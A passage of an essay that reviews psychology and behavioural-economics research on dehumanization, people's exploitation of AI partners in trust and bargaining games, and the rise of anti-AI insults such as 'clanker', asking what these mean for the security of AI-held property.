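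The fourth experiment instead tested whether harming someone affects how much mind people see in them. People imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or to punish an evil person who enjoyed making others suffer. Those who imagined doing it for money saw less mind in the stranger than people who imagined no harm (3.91 against 4.46). Those who imagined it as punishment saw slightly more, but this difference was not significant.

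The fifth experiment repeated the fourth with a sleeping stranger, to whom people already attributed much less mind. The $10 no longer lowered the ratings, but people who imagined punishing the stranger attributed more mind to them (3.60) than people who did not (2.98). Rai and colleagues suggest that people who want to punish need a victim who can deserve and understand the punishment, and will attribute more mind to the victim if necessary.

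The main finding has held up so far. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one for this paper, a study published in 2024 with 855 participants, which FORRT counts as successful. That study tested only one of the paper's results.

#### The published replies

Fincher and colleagues objected that the definition of dehumanization was too narrow. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) answered in *Reply to Fincher et al* that their critics did not dispute the results and that the narrow definition was deliberate. Both sides accept that seeing less mind in victims leads to apathy toward them, which makes it easier to harm them for gain. They disagree about whether other kinds of dehumanization lead to punishment.

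Some earlier evidence suggests that people who dehumanize others treat them more harshly. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) found that people who dehumanized offenders chose harsher and longer sentences and thought the offenders less suitable for rehabilitation. This held regardless of the crime, and neither outrage nor dislike of the offender explained it. But the study measured dehumanization by asking about traits, including being "mechanical and cold, like a robot", and coldness is a fault as well as a departure from human nature. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) attributes the effect to such faults.

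Calling an AI a machine is not a criticism, so the finding about sentences would apply to an AI only if people also thought badly of it.

### What happened in Nazi propaganda

Online surveys cannot show whether denial of mind comes before real violence. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for this pattern in English translations of 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. They extracted the passages about Jews, roughly 57,000 words in all, and measured the monthly share of words that refer to agency, such as "plan", and to experience, such as "hurt". They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces moved from limited shootings to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians.

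In the years before that date, experience words about Jews became significantly rarer, while agency words showed no clear trend. In the same documents, both kinds of words became more common in passages that were not about Jews, so the decline did not reflect a general change in style. Growing hostility does not seem to explain the decline either, since negative emotion words showed no trend.

After July 1941, agency words became more common. Words such as "plans" and "evil" appeared more often and "benevolent" less often. Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists began to demonize Jews, portraying them as clever schemers who were morally subhuman. The propagandists may have done this to ease the consciences of the killers, many of whom found shooting civilians traumatic, or because the war was going badly and Germany's supposed enemies now seemed more dangerous.

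The later finding is less certain than the earlier one. Agency words rose immediately by 0.47 in the passages about Jews and by 0.45 in the passages unrelated to Jews, so wartime propaganda may simply have discussed plans more. The two sets of passages diverged in the following months, but the upward turn in the passages about Jews narrowly missed statistical significance.

The study's data also have large gaps. Fewer than a fifth of the months before July 1941 had enough text to analyse, compared with more than half of the later ones. One person selected all the passages, and many of the effects were small. Landry and colleagues call their results suggestive. A count of words in propaganda shows what the regime wanted people to think about Jews, but not how many believed it or whether the belief made anyone kill.

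### Less than human, or only hated

Landry's later work with other colleagues addressed the sceptics' claim that dehumanization is just dislike. The 2025 paper uses a different measure from Rai's. Participants look at a picture of human evolution, from an ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and rate how "evolved" a group is. Bruneau (2018) notes that openly rating other people as more like animals is still common in many conflicts.

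The researchers first combined 120 earlier samples, with about 128,000 participants in total. Support for violence correlated more strongly with dehumanization (0.35) than with dislike (0.16). When they put both into one model, each additional standard deviation of dehumanization was associated with 0.30 standard deviations more support for violence, and dislike no longer had a significant effect. This comparison was somewhat unfair to the sceptics, because most of the earlier studies had measured dislike only as cold feelings, and anger and prejudice were better predictors.

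They therefore ran new surveys with 3,773 people caught up in or watching real conflicts. Russians and Ukrainians rated each other, as did Israelis and Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India. Americans rated Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and paedophiles. This time the researchers measured contempt, anger, disgust and hatred, as well as beliefs that the group was immoral or stupid. Dehumanization still predicted support for extreme violence in every sample.

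They also asked the 1,180 people who had given a group a low rating what they had meant. Of these, 59% said they believed the group was in some sense less than human, and 41% said they had been expressing some other attitude. Those who held the belief supported violence more, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, even when their ratings and dislike were the same as the others'. Smith's account and the sceptics' account therefore each fit a large share of these people.

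Finally, the researchers ran an experiment with 753 Americans. Since making people more hateful would be unethical, they used an intervention that had already reduced both dehumanization and support for violence. They tested whether the fall in dehumanization explained the fall in support for violence after controlling for changes in dislike. They concluded that dehumanization can itself promote support for violence, though the design provides only limited evidence about which change came first.

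In the combined studies, dehumanization predicted violence most strongly when the target was a wartime enemy or someone who had broken a moral norm. This fits poorly with Rai's distinction, because these are the cases where people are most likely to think the victim deserves it. Landry and colleagues argue that believing a group is subhuman can make it seem depraved beyond reform, so that violence against it looks righteous.

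The two teams may be measuring different things. Phillips, in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*, distinguishes thinking that someone is not biologically human from thinking that they lack a deep commitment to good values. A person can deny a terrorist's humanity in the second sense while still believing the terrorist has a fully capable mind. That would raise support for punishment on Landry's measure but not show up on Rai's.

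### Greed and revenge against an AI

Landry's picture scale doesn't work for AI, because everyone would correctly place an AI outside its range. But people can deny that an AI has a mind or suspect that it lacks good values, and the evidence from humans suggests that these two beliefs would lead to different kinds of harm.

If a government wanted to spend AIs' savings on hospitals, that would be harm for gain, and people who think AIs feel nothing should accept it more easily. The size of the effect is hard to guess, because John and the nameless man in the thumb experiment were both plainly human, which covers only a small part of the range between a person and a machine. The case of the sleeping stranger suggests that once people see very little mind in a victim, seeing even less may not matter, and the public may already see about that little in AI.

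Animals are the closest nonhuman parallel. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* (2023) reports an experiment in which leading people to see more capacity to feel in animals was associated with less willingness to harm them for gain, an effect distinct from that of seeing them as able to think. This evidence came from a mediation analysis, and some of the overall differences between groups were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The same approach would probably protect AIs less than animals, since many people doubt that anything without a living body can feel.

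Suppose a man who has lost his job wants to smash a server. If he wants revenge, Rai's theory implies that he must think the AI did something on purpose. People also attack machines without this belief, as when they kick a vending machine that kept their money. But a sustained campaign against AI property needs a stronger motive than a moment's frustration, and blame is the obvious one.

Rai and colleagues think that people who punish want the victim to feel it and to understand why. If so, an AI that feels nothing would be an unsatisfying target. But participants in the token game described earlier chose to punish an AI even though they knew it would not be aware of the punishment. Gray and colleagues' survey is also evidence against this view, since judgements of who deserves punishment correlated with perceived agency and hardly at all with perceived experience. People may punish only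 targets they think can plan, whether or not they think those targets can feel pain.

If so, people could harm AI out of either greed or revenge, since they usually see it as having moderate agency and little feeling. Late Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews with the same combination, as cold schemers, though in their case the claim that they lacked feeling was a lie.

Anger may also lead people to attribute more mind to its target. People who imagined punishing the sleeping stranger attributed more mind to the stranger, and people who want to punish an AI might do the same. If so, the increase in how much mind people attribute to AI in the AIMS survey could reflect growing respect or, since perceived threat rose too, growing suspicion.

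### From killing to stealing

None of these studies measured theft. An unnamed payer provides the $2 million for breaking a thumb, so the stranger is injured but loses no money. Sweatshop labour is closer to theft, because the buyer of a cheap shirt gains from somebody else's low pay, but Rai and colleagues averaged it with experiments on animals and give no separate figure. The Behavioral Scientist article *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, a popular account of the research, gives shooting someone to steal their money as an example of instrumental violence, but it focuses on the shooting.

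Theft could depend less than injury on denying the victim's mind. Most people find it hard to hurt someone physically, so denying the victim's mind could remove a strong inhibition. Taking money from a stranger who never learns who did it is easier to begin with. And if courts protected AIs' property as they protect companies' property, a lack of sympathy for AIs might do them little harm.

It is also unclear which part of the mind matters for ownership. Breaking someone's thumb is wrong most obviously because it hurts, while people value their savings mainly because they help them carry out plans. In Rai's first experiment, approval of profitable harm was linked to seeing little agency in the victims (−0.41) at least as strongly as to seeing little experience in them (−0.35). In the study of drone strikes, the significant links were with experience and with love and compassion.

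The history of colonization gives some support to the importance of agency. Landry and colleagues mention that some European colonizers may have felt warmly toward indigenous peoples and still thought they lacked the "rational soul" of a full human. These colonizers could take part in dispossession without hatred while denying that the people they dispossessed had reason. An AI that manages a fund is hard to accuse of lacking reason, so people who wanted its money would need a different excuse. Rai and colleagues also list colonization and slavery among the atrocities for gain that dehumanization still makes possible, but they infer this from experiments that did not test historical cases.

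Another difficulty is that the denial may come after the violence or theft. People in the fourth experiment saw less mind in a stranger after imagining hurting the stranger for $10, so those who took land or labour may have come to despise their victims afterwards, to live with what they had done. If so, denial of mind would help to keep a dispossession going without having caused it. Companies that profit from an AI's unpaid work would have the same motive to insist that it feels nothing, so their insistence would be poor evidence, though they might well be right.

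The Nazi case cannot settle whether denying people's minds leads to theft. The German state took much of the property of German Jews in the 1930s, before the mass killing, so the decline in experience words also covers the years of robbery. But a slow trend over more than a decade would coincide with almost anything that happened during it. The regime also justified the robbery by claiming that Jews had got their wealth dishonestly, and accusing people of dishonesty implies that they have minds. A thief who can present the theft as recovering stolen goods does not need to think of the owner as an animal. People who believe that AI companies built their systems from other people's work without paying for it can already make a similar claim.

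Denial of mind may contribute to violence and theft mainly through its effect on bystanders. Rai and colleagues suspect that comparing Jews to rats did less to fuel the hatred of Nazi officials than to reduce the sympathy of ordinary Germans, who then did not intervene. This too is an interpretation, because their experiments asked participants to approve of harm or to imagine doing it, and did not test whether anyone would protest. This explanation fits the seizure of AI property better than it fits most violence, though, because a state needs only a few officials to confiscate savings, and the great majority of citizens would only have to let it happen.

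## How people treat machines when money is at stake

Few people have had to decide what happens to a machine's money, but economists have put thousands in that position using games in which players' choices determine how much real money they take home. The sums are small, but participants make real choices instead of only imagining or judging harm.

A player can treat a machine badly because they expect it to cheat, and so refuse to deal with it, or because they expect it to cooperate, and so take advantage of it. Distrust deprives an AI of business but not of its savings, while exploitation takes something from it. Years of honest dealing should reduce distrust, but they also show an exploiter that the machine is a safe target.

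### Doubt about what algorithms can do

Distrust of machines is the older research subject. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

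Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was smaller when the alternative was their own judgement, and among forecasting experts.

Both findings make sense if people judge algorithms task by task. In 2025 Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that people prefer an AI to a human only when they think the AI is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. The preference for AI is also weaker when researchers measure what people do instead of what they say.

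Algorithm aversion looks mostly like doubt about machines' performance, although *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a prejudice. It varies more from task to task than prejudice against a group usually does. People want human advice about medical decisions and hiring, where they may reasonably think a machine will miss something, but accept a machine's estimate elsewhere.

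Doubt about competence does not explain all aversion to AI. People apply a double standard when they lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. They also generally prefer human art to AI art, although they often cannot tell the two apart. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) cites a bargaining experiment by Erlei and colleagues in which many people chose a human opponent over an AI even when the choice cost them money. They may have feared the AI's skill, but doubt about its competence cannot explain their choice, because a weak opponent is an advantage in bargaining.

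An AI whose customers felt this way would earn less. It would have no particular reason to fear for what it had already saved.

### Trusting a machine and taking its money

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments, reported in *Algorithm exploitation*, to test whether people who refuse to cooperate with a machine distrust it or exploit it. Their clearest evidence came from the Trust game, which two players play once for points worth two cents each.

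The first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Betrayal therefore earns the second player an extra 30 points (60 cents) and costs the first player 70 points ($1.40).

Each participant played against either an anonymous human or an AI that cooperated as often as people in the same role had. The researchers also asked participants what they expected the other player to do. They ran three other games in the same way.

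| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, moving first | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, moving second | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human in every game, but second movers in the Trust game repaid the AI less than half as often as they repaid a human. Distrust cannot explain this, because the AI had already cooperated when the second mover chose. Only 150 people reached that choice, 73 facing a human and 77 facing an AI, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

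The Trust game closely resembles Salib and Goldstein's example of an AI that delivers a vaccine design and then waits for payment. The first mover can keep a sure 30 points or trust the second mover for a chance of 70, so trusting earns more on average only if second movers return the trust more than 43% of the time. Americans returned trust often enough that trusting them earned a human about 53 points on average, but an AI about 24. An AI that wanted money would do better to refuse any legally unenforceable deal with an anonymous American.

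#### Greed without rivalry

The Stag Hunt tests whether people also betrayed the AI for the pleasure of beating a machine. If both players cooperate, each gets 100 points. A player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Defecting on a cooperative partner therefore leaves the partner with nothing but also halves the defector's own earnings. Someone who cared most about beating the machine would accept that loss. But 80% of participants cooperated with the AI, not significantly fewer than the 86% who cooperated with a human. People mostly betrayed the AI only when they gained from it.

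In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time, and each gains by defecting if the other cooperates. Among participants who expected the other player to cooperate, 54% cooperated with an AI and 71% with a human in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the figures were 57% and 73%.

Karpus and colleagues then designed a game in which a machine does a person an obvious favour. At one stage the machine can take its money and end the game, or pass the decision back to the participant, in which case it can't earn more than it could have taken. The participant then either splits four stars evenly or keeps them all, with each star worth 50 cents. When the other player was human, 43% of participants split the stars, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if the other player was an AI.

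People usually treat human outgroups differently. Karpus and colleagues cite a large review of the same kinds of games, which found that people cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them. Their own participants expected the AI to cooperate and took its money anyway. This supports the view that AI property would be easier to take because taking it brings little guilt, but not the view that people would rob AI as a rival. The Stag Hunt result counts somewhat against the rival view.

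Karpus and colleagues offer possible reasons for the lack of guilt. People may not mind inequality when the poorer party is a machine. They may also think that a machine's cooperation is no sacrifice, because it only does what its programming requires, so they owe it nothing in return. If the second reason is right, people might be more grateful to an AI that visibly weighed its own interests. The Corion experiments suggest that such autonomy would also make people somewhat more suspicious of it.

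### Japan

In 2021, another team led by Karpus ran the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma in Japan, using instructions translated from the American experiments. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 Japanese participants with the 604 Americans who had played the same games earlier.

In Japan, 56% of second movers repaid an AI's trust, compared with 34% in the United States. Trusting a Japanese player therefore earned an AI about 39 points on average, compared with a guaranteed 30 if it did not trust them. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with the AI and with humans at almost the same rate (42% and 41%).

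The emotional difference was larger. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The Japanese participants in this group also felt angrier and more disappointed about the outcome than the Americans did.

It is hard to say whether exploitation was absent in Japan or only milder. Japanese second movers repaid humans 66% of the time, ten percentage points more often than they repaid AIs. That gap was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. There is stronger evidence that the two countries differ, at least in the Trust game.

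Karpus and colleagues mention that Japan's religious traditions, in which objects can have souls, might explain the result, but they also cite a survey of 50 studies in which people in Japan and Korea saw robots less positively than Westerners did. Whatever the cause, the result shows that people do not exploit machines equally everywhere. An AI that could choose where to keep its money would have some reason to prefer a country where people felt it was wrong to take it, although a game between strangers is a poor guide to what a country's parliament or tax office would do.

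### When people do expect the worst

People trust machines in some experiments but not in others. Fabian Dvorak of the University of Konstanz and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, for five economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes made one player's decisions. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that people who knew ChatGPT was deciding expected it to be selfish. They offered less money, cooperated less and settled for safe choices. ChatGPT was mostly generous, so the humans' caution caused the losses in every game except one about matching choices.

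Players who were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved as they did with a person. The ChatGPT label made them treat the other player worse, in this case by lowering their expectations, as a label would for a human outgroup. Samson and Zaleskiewicz's participants were similarly distrustful when they read that an AI was self-interested.

The difference may be partly because Karpus and colleagues told most participants that the AI was being developed to reason much as people do. This cannot fully explain it, because in their repeat of the experiment, participants who were told nothing about how the AI reasoned still expected it to cooperate. The American experiments also predate ChatGPT, and people who have since used chatbots may have formed firmer expectations of AI.

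#### Playing more than once

Business relationships usually involve repeated dealings, and Salib and Goldstein's case for AI property rights depends on repeated trade. The economic evidence on the effects of repetition is mixed.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, had people at Jaume I University in Spain play the prisoner's dilemma against other people or an artificial agent. In single games, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human, unlike the Americans in Karpus's experiments. When they played the same partner for a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent than with a human. People who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to defect if the partner was an agent than if it was a human.

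Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat beforehand raised that to 84%, and chatting before every round made almost no further difference. People who chatted every round cooperated with the AI about eight percentage points more than other participants did with a human, but the difference was only marginally significant and faded in later games.

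People also played differently against the AI. An estimated 40% cooperated throughout, compared with 15% against a human, where the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move. The AI nearly always opened by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first.

One difference between the two experiments is whether players can foresee the end. A game with a fixed number of rounds has the weakness that Salib and Goldstein identified in trade with a known final deal, while in Anwar and Georgalos's games another round was always likely. Conversation probably mattered more than this difference, since cooperation was far lower without it under the same rules. But Anwar and Georgalos had no group of people playing each other in silence, so their experiment cannot show how large the gap between humans and machines was before anyone talked.

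Economic theory gives a threshold above which cooperation in a repeated game should last. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that this threshold predicted people's behaviour better when they played an algorithm that maximized its own profit. The finding fits Salib and Goldstein's argument. People seem to deal with such a machine in a calculating way, as long as doing so pays.

### Dividing money with a machine

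The games described so far had two players. In a group, people can also choose whom to deal with, and an AI might lose out because others exclude it from the deal or because they give it a smaller share. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) measured both effects in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*.

The analysis covered 2,234 Americans who bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division, with or without the third. The points lost value every second, from about 25 pence each to nothing after two minutes, so delay hurt everyone. Each group played ten rounds. The screen labelled every opponent as "Human" or "AI", but people made all the decisions, and nobody knew their own label. Any difference in earnings between the labels therefore came from how others treated them.

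In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.73 a round and players labelled Human earned £0.88, a difference of about 18%. Players labelled AI took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled Human, and received less when they did take part. These smaller shares accounted for about 71% of the earnings gap, and exclusion from agreements accounted for the rest.

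When a player labelled Human faced one human and one AI, their opening offer gave the human 3.3 points on average and the AI 2.4. The gap in earnings was nearly twice as large in groups with one AI and two humans as in groups with two AIs and one human, and it did not shrink over the ten rounds. AIs got less than humans even in agreements that all three players accepted.

The experiment found little evidence that people personally profited from a particular AI partner. In two-player deals, those who settled with an AI kept 5.37 of the 12 points and those who settled with a human kept 5.26, a difference that could be chance. Players may have thought that an AI deserved less or that it would accept less, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

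For an AI trying to earn money lawfully, a loss of this kind works like a private tax on every deal. It would slow the growth of the AI's savings but not take away what it had already earned, so it is a much smaller threat than even a moderate yearly risk of losing everything. The result may be more relevant to legislatures, where people also divide a common pot by majority vote and an AI would have no vote.

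### Games in which the label made no difference

Some experiments find nothing, and their designs help to show where the bias comes from.

Zhuang and colleagues adapted a classic method for producing discrimination from trivial differences between groups. Their 500 participants guessed whether a cloud of dots held more or fewer than a given number. They then awarded points, worth money, to another "agent" that had guessed either the same way or differently. Half believed the agent was an AI and half believed it was a person. Participants favoured an agent that agreed with them to the same degree whether they thought it was an AI or a person. The researchers had expected more discrimination against AI, and they designed the study to detect even a small difference.

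This is good evidence that people do not automatically treat a disagreeing AI worse than a disagreeing person. But participants could not keep any of the points, so greed played no part in their choices. Each also dealt with only one kind of agent and never had to choose between a human and an AI. In Godazgar's bargaining game, the gap in opening offers was about 0.8 points when a player faced one opponent of each kind, and about 0.5 when both opponents had the same label. Seeing a human and an AI side by side seems to make the bias worse, and a public debate about whether to tax AIs or people would present them that way.

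*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 people in groups of four, in which the fourth player was a computer program labelled as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, players had 100 tokens and could put any number into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every player in the group, including the contributor. The label changed average contributions by less than half a token, and a statistical test ruled out a difference as large as five tokens.

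The players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had contributed. They also could not hurt the AI alone, because for every token a player kept back, the AI and the two human teammates each lost 0.375 tokens. An AI whose money sits in a fund with human investors is in a similar position, which suggests that mixing an AI's assets with people's own would protect the AI's assets better than asking people to be fair.

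*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, combining 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. All of the studies matched the machine's performance to a human's, so doubt about the machine's competence can't explain the results. People trusted machines about as much as they trusted humans, but they were less generous and helpful to machines by about 0.65 standard deviations, a medium-to-large difference. They also showed less moral engagement, which includes guilt, by 0.38 standard deviations.

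In games where each player's outcome depends on what the other does, the difference in how people treated human and machine partners was small (0.09 standard deviations) and not significant. Karpus and colleagues used games of this kind, so the very large gap they found among second movers is probably unusual. The results for generosity and guilt come from only nine and eight studies, respectively, but were very similar across those studies. On average, people seem willing to cooperate with machines but unwilling to be generous to them.

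### Whether a human behind the machine restores fairness

An AI's earnings may also belong partly to humans. These part-owners might defend the AI's assets in court, and they would also help the AI if other people treated it more fairly out of concern for the owners.

According to Fu and colleagues, Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis found that people care more about fairness toward an AI when its earnings benefit a human. Fu and colleagues also cite a study by Ozkes and others in which people bargained over a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Participants hardly distinguished between algorithms and humans overall, but they were more willing to give up money when a person would receive the algorithm's earnings.

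In other experiments, it made less difference whether the machine was playing for a person or institution. Karpus and colleagues repeated their Trust game and told half of the participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and people still exploited it. People also exploited Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' agent, which acted on behalf of a human. In Dvorak's games, a human player received everything that ChatGPT earned, and other players still held back.

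Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that players labelled AI were independent agents, and told others that people might have delegated their decisions to an AI. Players labelled AI earned £0.160 a round less than humans in the first case and £0.148 less in the second. The two gaps were nearly equal, although the equivalence test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). However, the instructions explained who was making the decisions and did not stress who would get the money.

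Fu and colleagues' own experiment suggests how these results might fit together. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants bargained over 100 points with another person, with GPT-5.4, or with GPT-5.4 when its earnings could go to another participant. After a rejected offer, bargaining continued, but the points were worth less.

People who made the opening offer gave a human 41.7 points on average and an AI 38.2. They gave the AI about the same amount, 38.3, when a human might benefit from its earnings. People who were offered less than half of the points accepted 86.0% of the AI's offers and 85.3% of the humans' offers. But they accepted 97.6% of the AI's offers when another person might benefit.

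Accepting an unequal offer and raising one's own offer both benefit the person behind the machine, but only raising one's offer costs the participant money. The AI almost always offered 40 points, and a participant who refused could get at most the equivalent of 40 in the next stage, and only by claiming everything. Refusing therefore meant giving up money for the satisfaction of turning down a bad deal. When a person stood to benefit from the AI's earnings, participants almost stopped refusing, but they did not give up money by raising their own offers.

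If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, human co-owners would protect an AI from spite more than from greed. People would be less willing to wreck a machine whose profits supported somebody's pension, but about as willing as before to bargain its share down. The evidence is thin, though. Each condition had only 26 people, who each bargained ten times, so the 86.0% figure comes from 129 offers that were far from independent. Fu and colleagues also avoided telling participants outright that another person would receive the AI's points. Participants had to infer this from learning that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings.

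### Destroying a machine's earnings

In the games above, people mostly decided how to share money that nobody owned yet, which is different from taking or destroying what an AI already has. Refusing a profitable offer is a mild form of destruction, since the machine loses its share and the person gives up their own. In Osaka, people refused such offers from an AI no more often than from a human. But Fu and colleagues cite a repeated game by Borthakur and others in which people rejected unfavourable offers more often when they came from an AI.

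The token game described earlier comes closer, but it measured punishment for a particular wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with oppositional interactions when their opponent was a machine than when it was a person, which is another hint of hostility, or at least of comfort with conflict. But only six studies measured this, and people might just be relieved to compete without hurting anyone's feelings.

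The money-burning game is a standard economic measure of spite in which people pay to reduce someone else's earnings and gain nothing from it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) used the game with human targets, some of whom had done their task by looking up a language model's estimate. Participants received 40 tokens, worth 40 pence, and could spend them to destroy part or all of another person's £1 bonus. The experiment tested whether they would pay to take away a reward they thought undeserved. The same game with an AI as the target would measure willingness to destroy AI wealth much more directly than a trust game does. To be convincing, it would need an AI that had earned its money and could spend it on something.

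### What sixty cents can show

Small stakes are less of a weakness than they seem for measuring indifference. Sparing the AI in the Trust game cost a participant 60 cents, and two thirds of Americans would not pay it. The same people seem very unlikely to give up $6,000 to spare it. Small stakes also suit comparisons between the treatment of humans and AIs, because participants faced the same temptation with either.

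The games are a worse guide to the size of the gap between how people treat humans and machines when a lot of money is involved. With $6,000 at stake, people might cheat human strangers more often too, which would shrink the machine's disadvantage even though its losses grew. Large sums also attract lawsuits and press coverage. The games were mostly anonymous and nobody could sue, so they show what people do when only their conscience restrains them. An AI with legal rights would depend much less on other people's consciences.

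The machines in these games also had nothing real to lose. Fu and colleagues told one group that the AI's points would not count toward anybody's pay, and Karpus and colleagues concede that an AI does not itself benefit from money. Taking points that would otherwise benefit nobody is sensible and arguably harmless. An AI that was saving to buy computing time would lose something when people took its money, whether or not it felt the loss, and people who understood that might treat it better.

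Godazgar, Zhuang and Mutzner all recruited through Prolific, which could bias the results in the other direction because its users show less moral concern for AI than Americans in general.

Nearly all of these experiments compare an AI with an anonymous person, who can feel hurt. The most useful addition would be a comparison with a company. Few people feel guilty about getting the better of an insurance company or a supermarket chain, yet companies hold enormous wealth in reasonable safety. If participants exploited a company as readily as they exploited an AI, the 34% in the Trust game would be weak evidence that AI property would be less secure than company property.

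## What anti-AI slurs express

Players in the economic games had to give up money to treat a machine fairly, whereas insulting a machine is free. In the summer of 2025, "clanker" became the favourite insult for machines on social media. If people are starting to see AI as an outgroup, their language is one of the first places to look for signs of it.

### From battle droids to chatbots

The science fiction writer William Tenn called film robots clankers in 1958, but Star Wars made the word famous. In the 2005 video game *Republic Commando*, soldiers fight robot troops that clank as they move. Prospect's *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025) traces the word's first use in the franchise to a soldier's line after a battle: "Back to the scrap heap, clankers!" The television series *The Clone Wars* made the word better known from 2008, and fans kept using it as a joke on Reddit.

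In Michigan Public's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025), the linguist Adam Aleksic recalls people posting in January 2025 that they needed a slur for AI. By July they were using "clanker." In a popular video from that month, a man and a woman shout the word three times at a delivery robot as they drive past it. Axios' *Clankers* (2025) reports that an X post about phoning customer service and getting a clanker drew more than 200,000 likes. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona used the word to promote a bill that would let callers speak to a human.

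Tan reports in *How 'clanker' became an anti-AI rallying cry* that posts about clankers had hundreds of millions of views on TikTok and Instagram by the end of August. Those views don't measure how many people use the word or approve of it, and some of the posts were complaints about it.

The word "clanker" was still causing arguments in 2026. In May the programmer Armin Ronacher, who created the web software Flask, had to explain why he kept using it on his blog. In October Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November. For *Anthropic Moves Us One Step Closer to Making 'Clanker' a Slur*, Dellinger (2026) asked the company what counts as abuse and got no reply before publication. The rule exempts ordinary frustration, so calling Claude a clanker after a bad answer would presumably be allowed.

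### Insults for machines and insults for people

"Clanker" belongs to a larger family of insults, and many of them are for human beings.

| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Machines | clanker, wireback, tinskin, copperblood |
| What AI produces | slop |
| People who use or defend AI | groksucker, bot-licker, slopper, second-hand thinker, prompstitute |
| People who oppose AI | Neo-Luddite |

"Slop" is the most respectable of the anti-AI slurs. The word once meant waste or animal feed. The Cambridge Dictionary added a sense covering poor-quality AI content in June 2025, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand the term.

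The insults for AI users mostly concern dependence. Mille World's *clanker botlicker grok sucker and the politics of hating machines* argues that they portray users as passive people whose thoughts are not really their own, and calls this a new class division based on who seems to think for themselves. According to Student Life's *Clanker* (2025), an opinion piece in a student newspaper, internet users also apply "clanker" to people who defend machines or question hostility toward them.

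The target of a slur can also change. In August 2025, Axios listed "cogsucker" among the words for bots, but the word now mostly refers to people who have relationships with AI, according to *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives* (Mütt, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu.

Insults for AI's defenders, such as "cogsucker," could matter more for AI property than insults for machines, such as "clanker." An AI's regular users are the people most likely to defend it, as GPT-4o's users did, and unlike a chatbot, they may well mind being insulted. If enough of them keep quiet to avoid ridicule, the AI loses some of the protection their attachment might have given it. Nobody has measured whether the insults silence people.

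### Whether "clanker" is a slur

Philosophers and linguists distinguish slurs from pejoratives in general, which are words that conventionally express contempt or a low opinion of something. Pejoratives can be about objects, habits or institutions. Mütt, summarizing the academic literature, describes a slur as a socially prohibited pejorative that expresses contempt for people because they belong to a recognized group.

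The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg similarly counted a derogatory word as a slur only if it disparages people for such things as race, religion, ethnic origin, gender, sexual orientation or sometimes political ideology. He doubted that anyone would call "stinkpotters", sailors' word for motorboat owners, a slur. Axios applied his test to "clanker" and concluded that "derogatory" was the better label.

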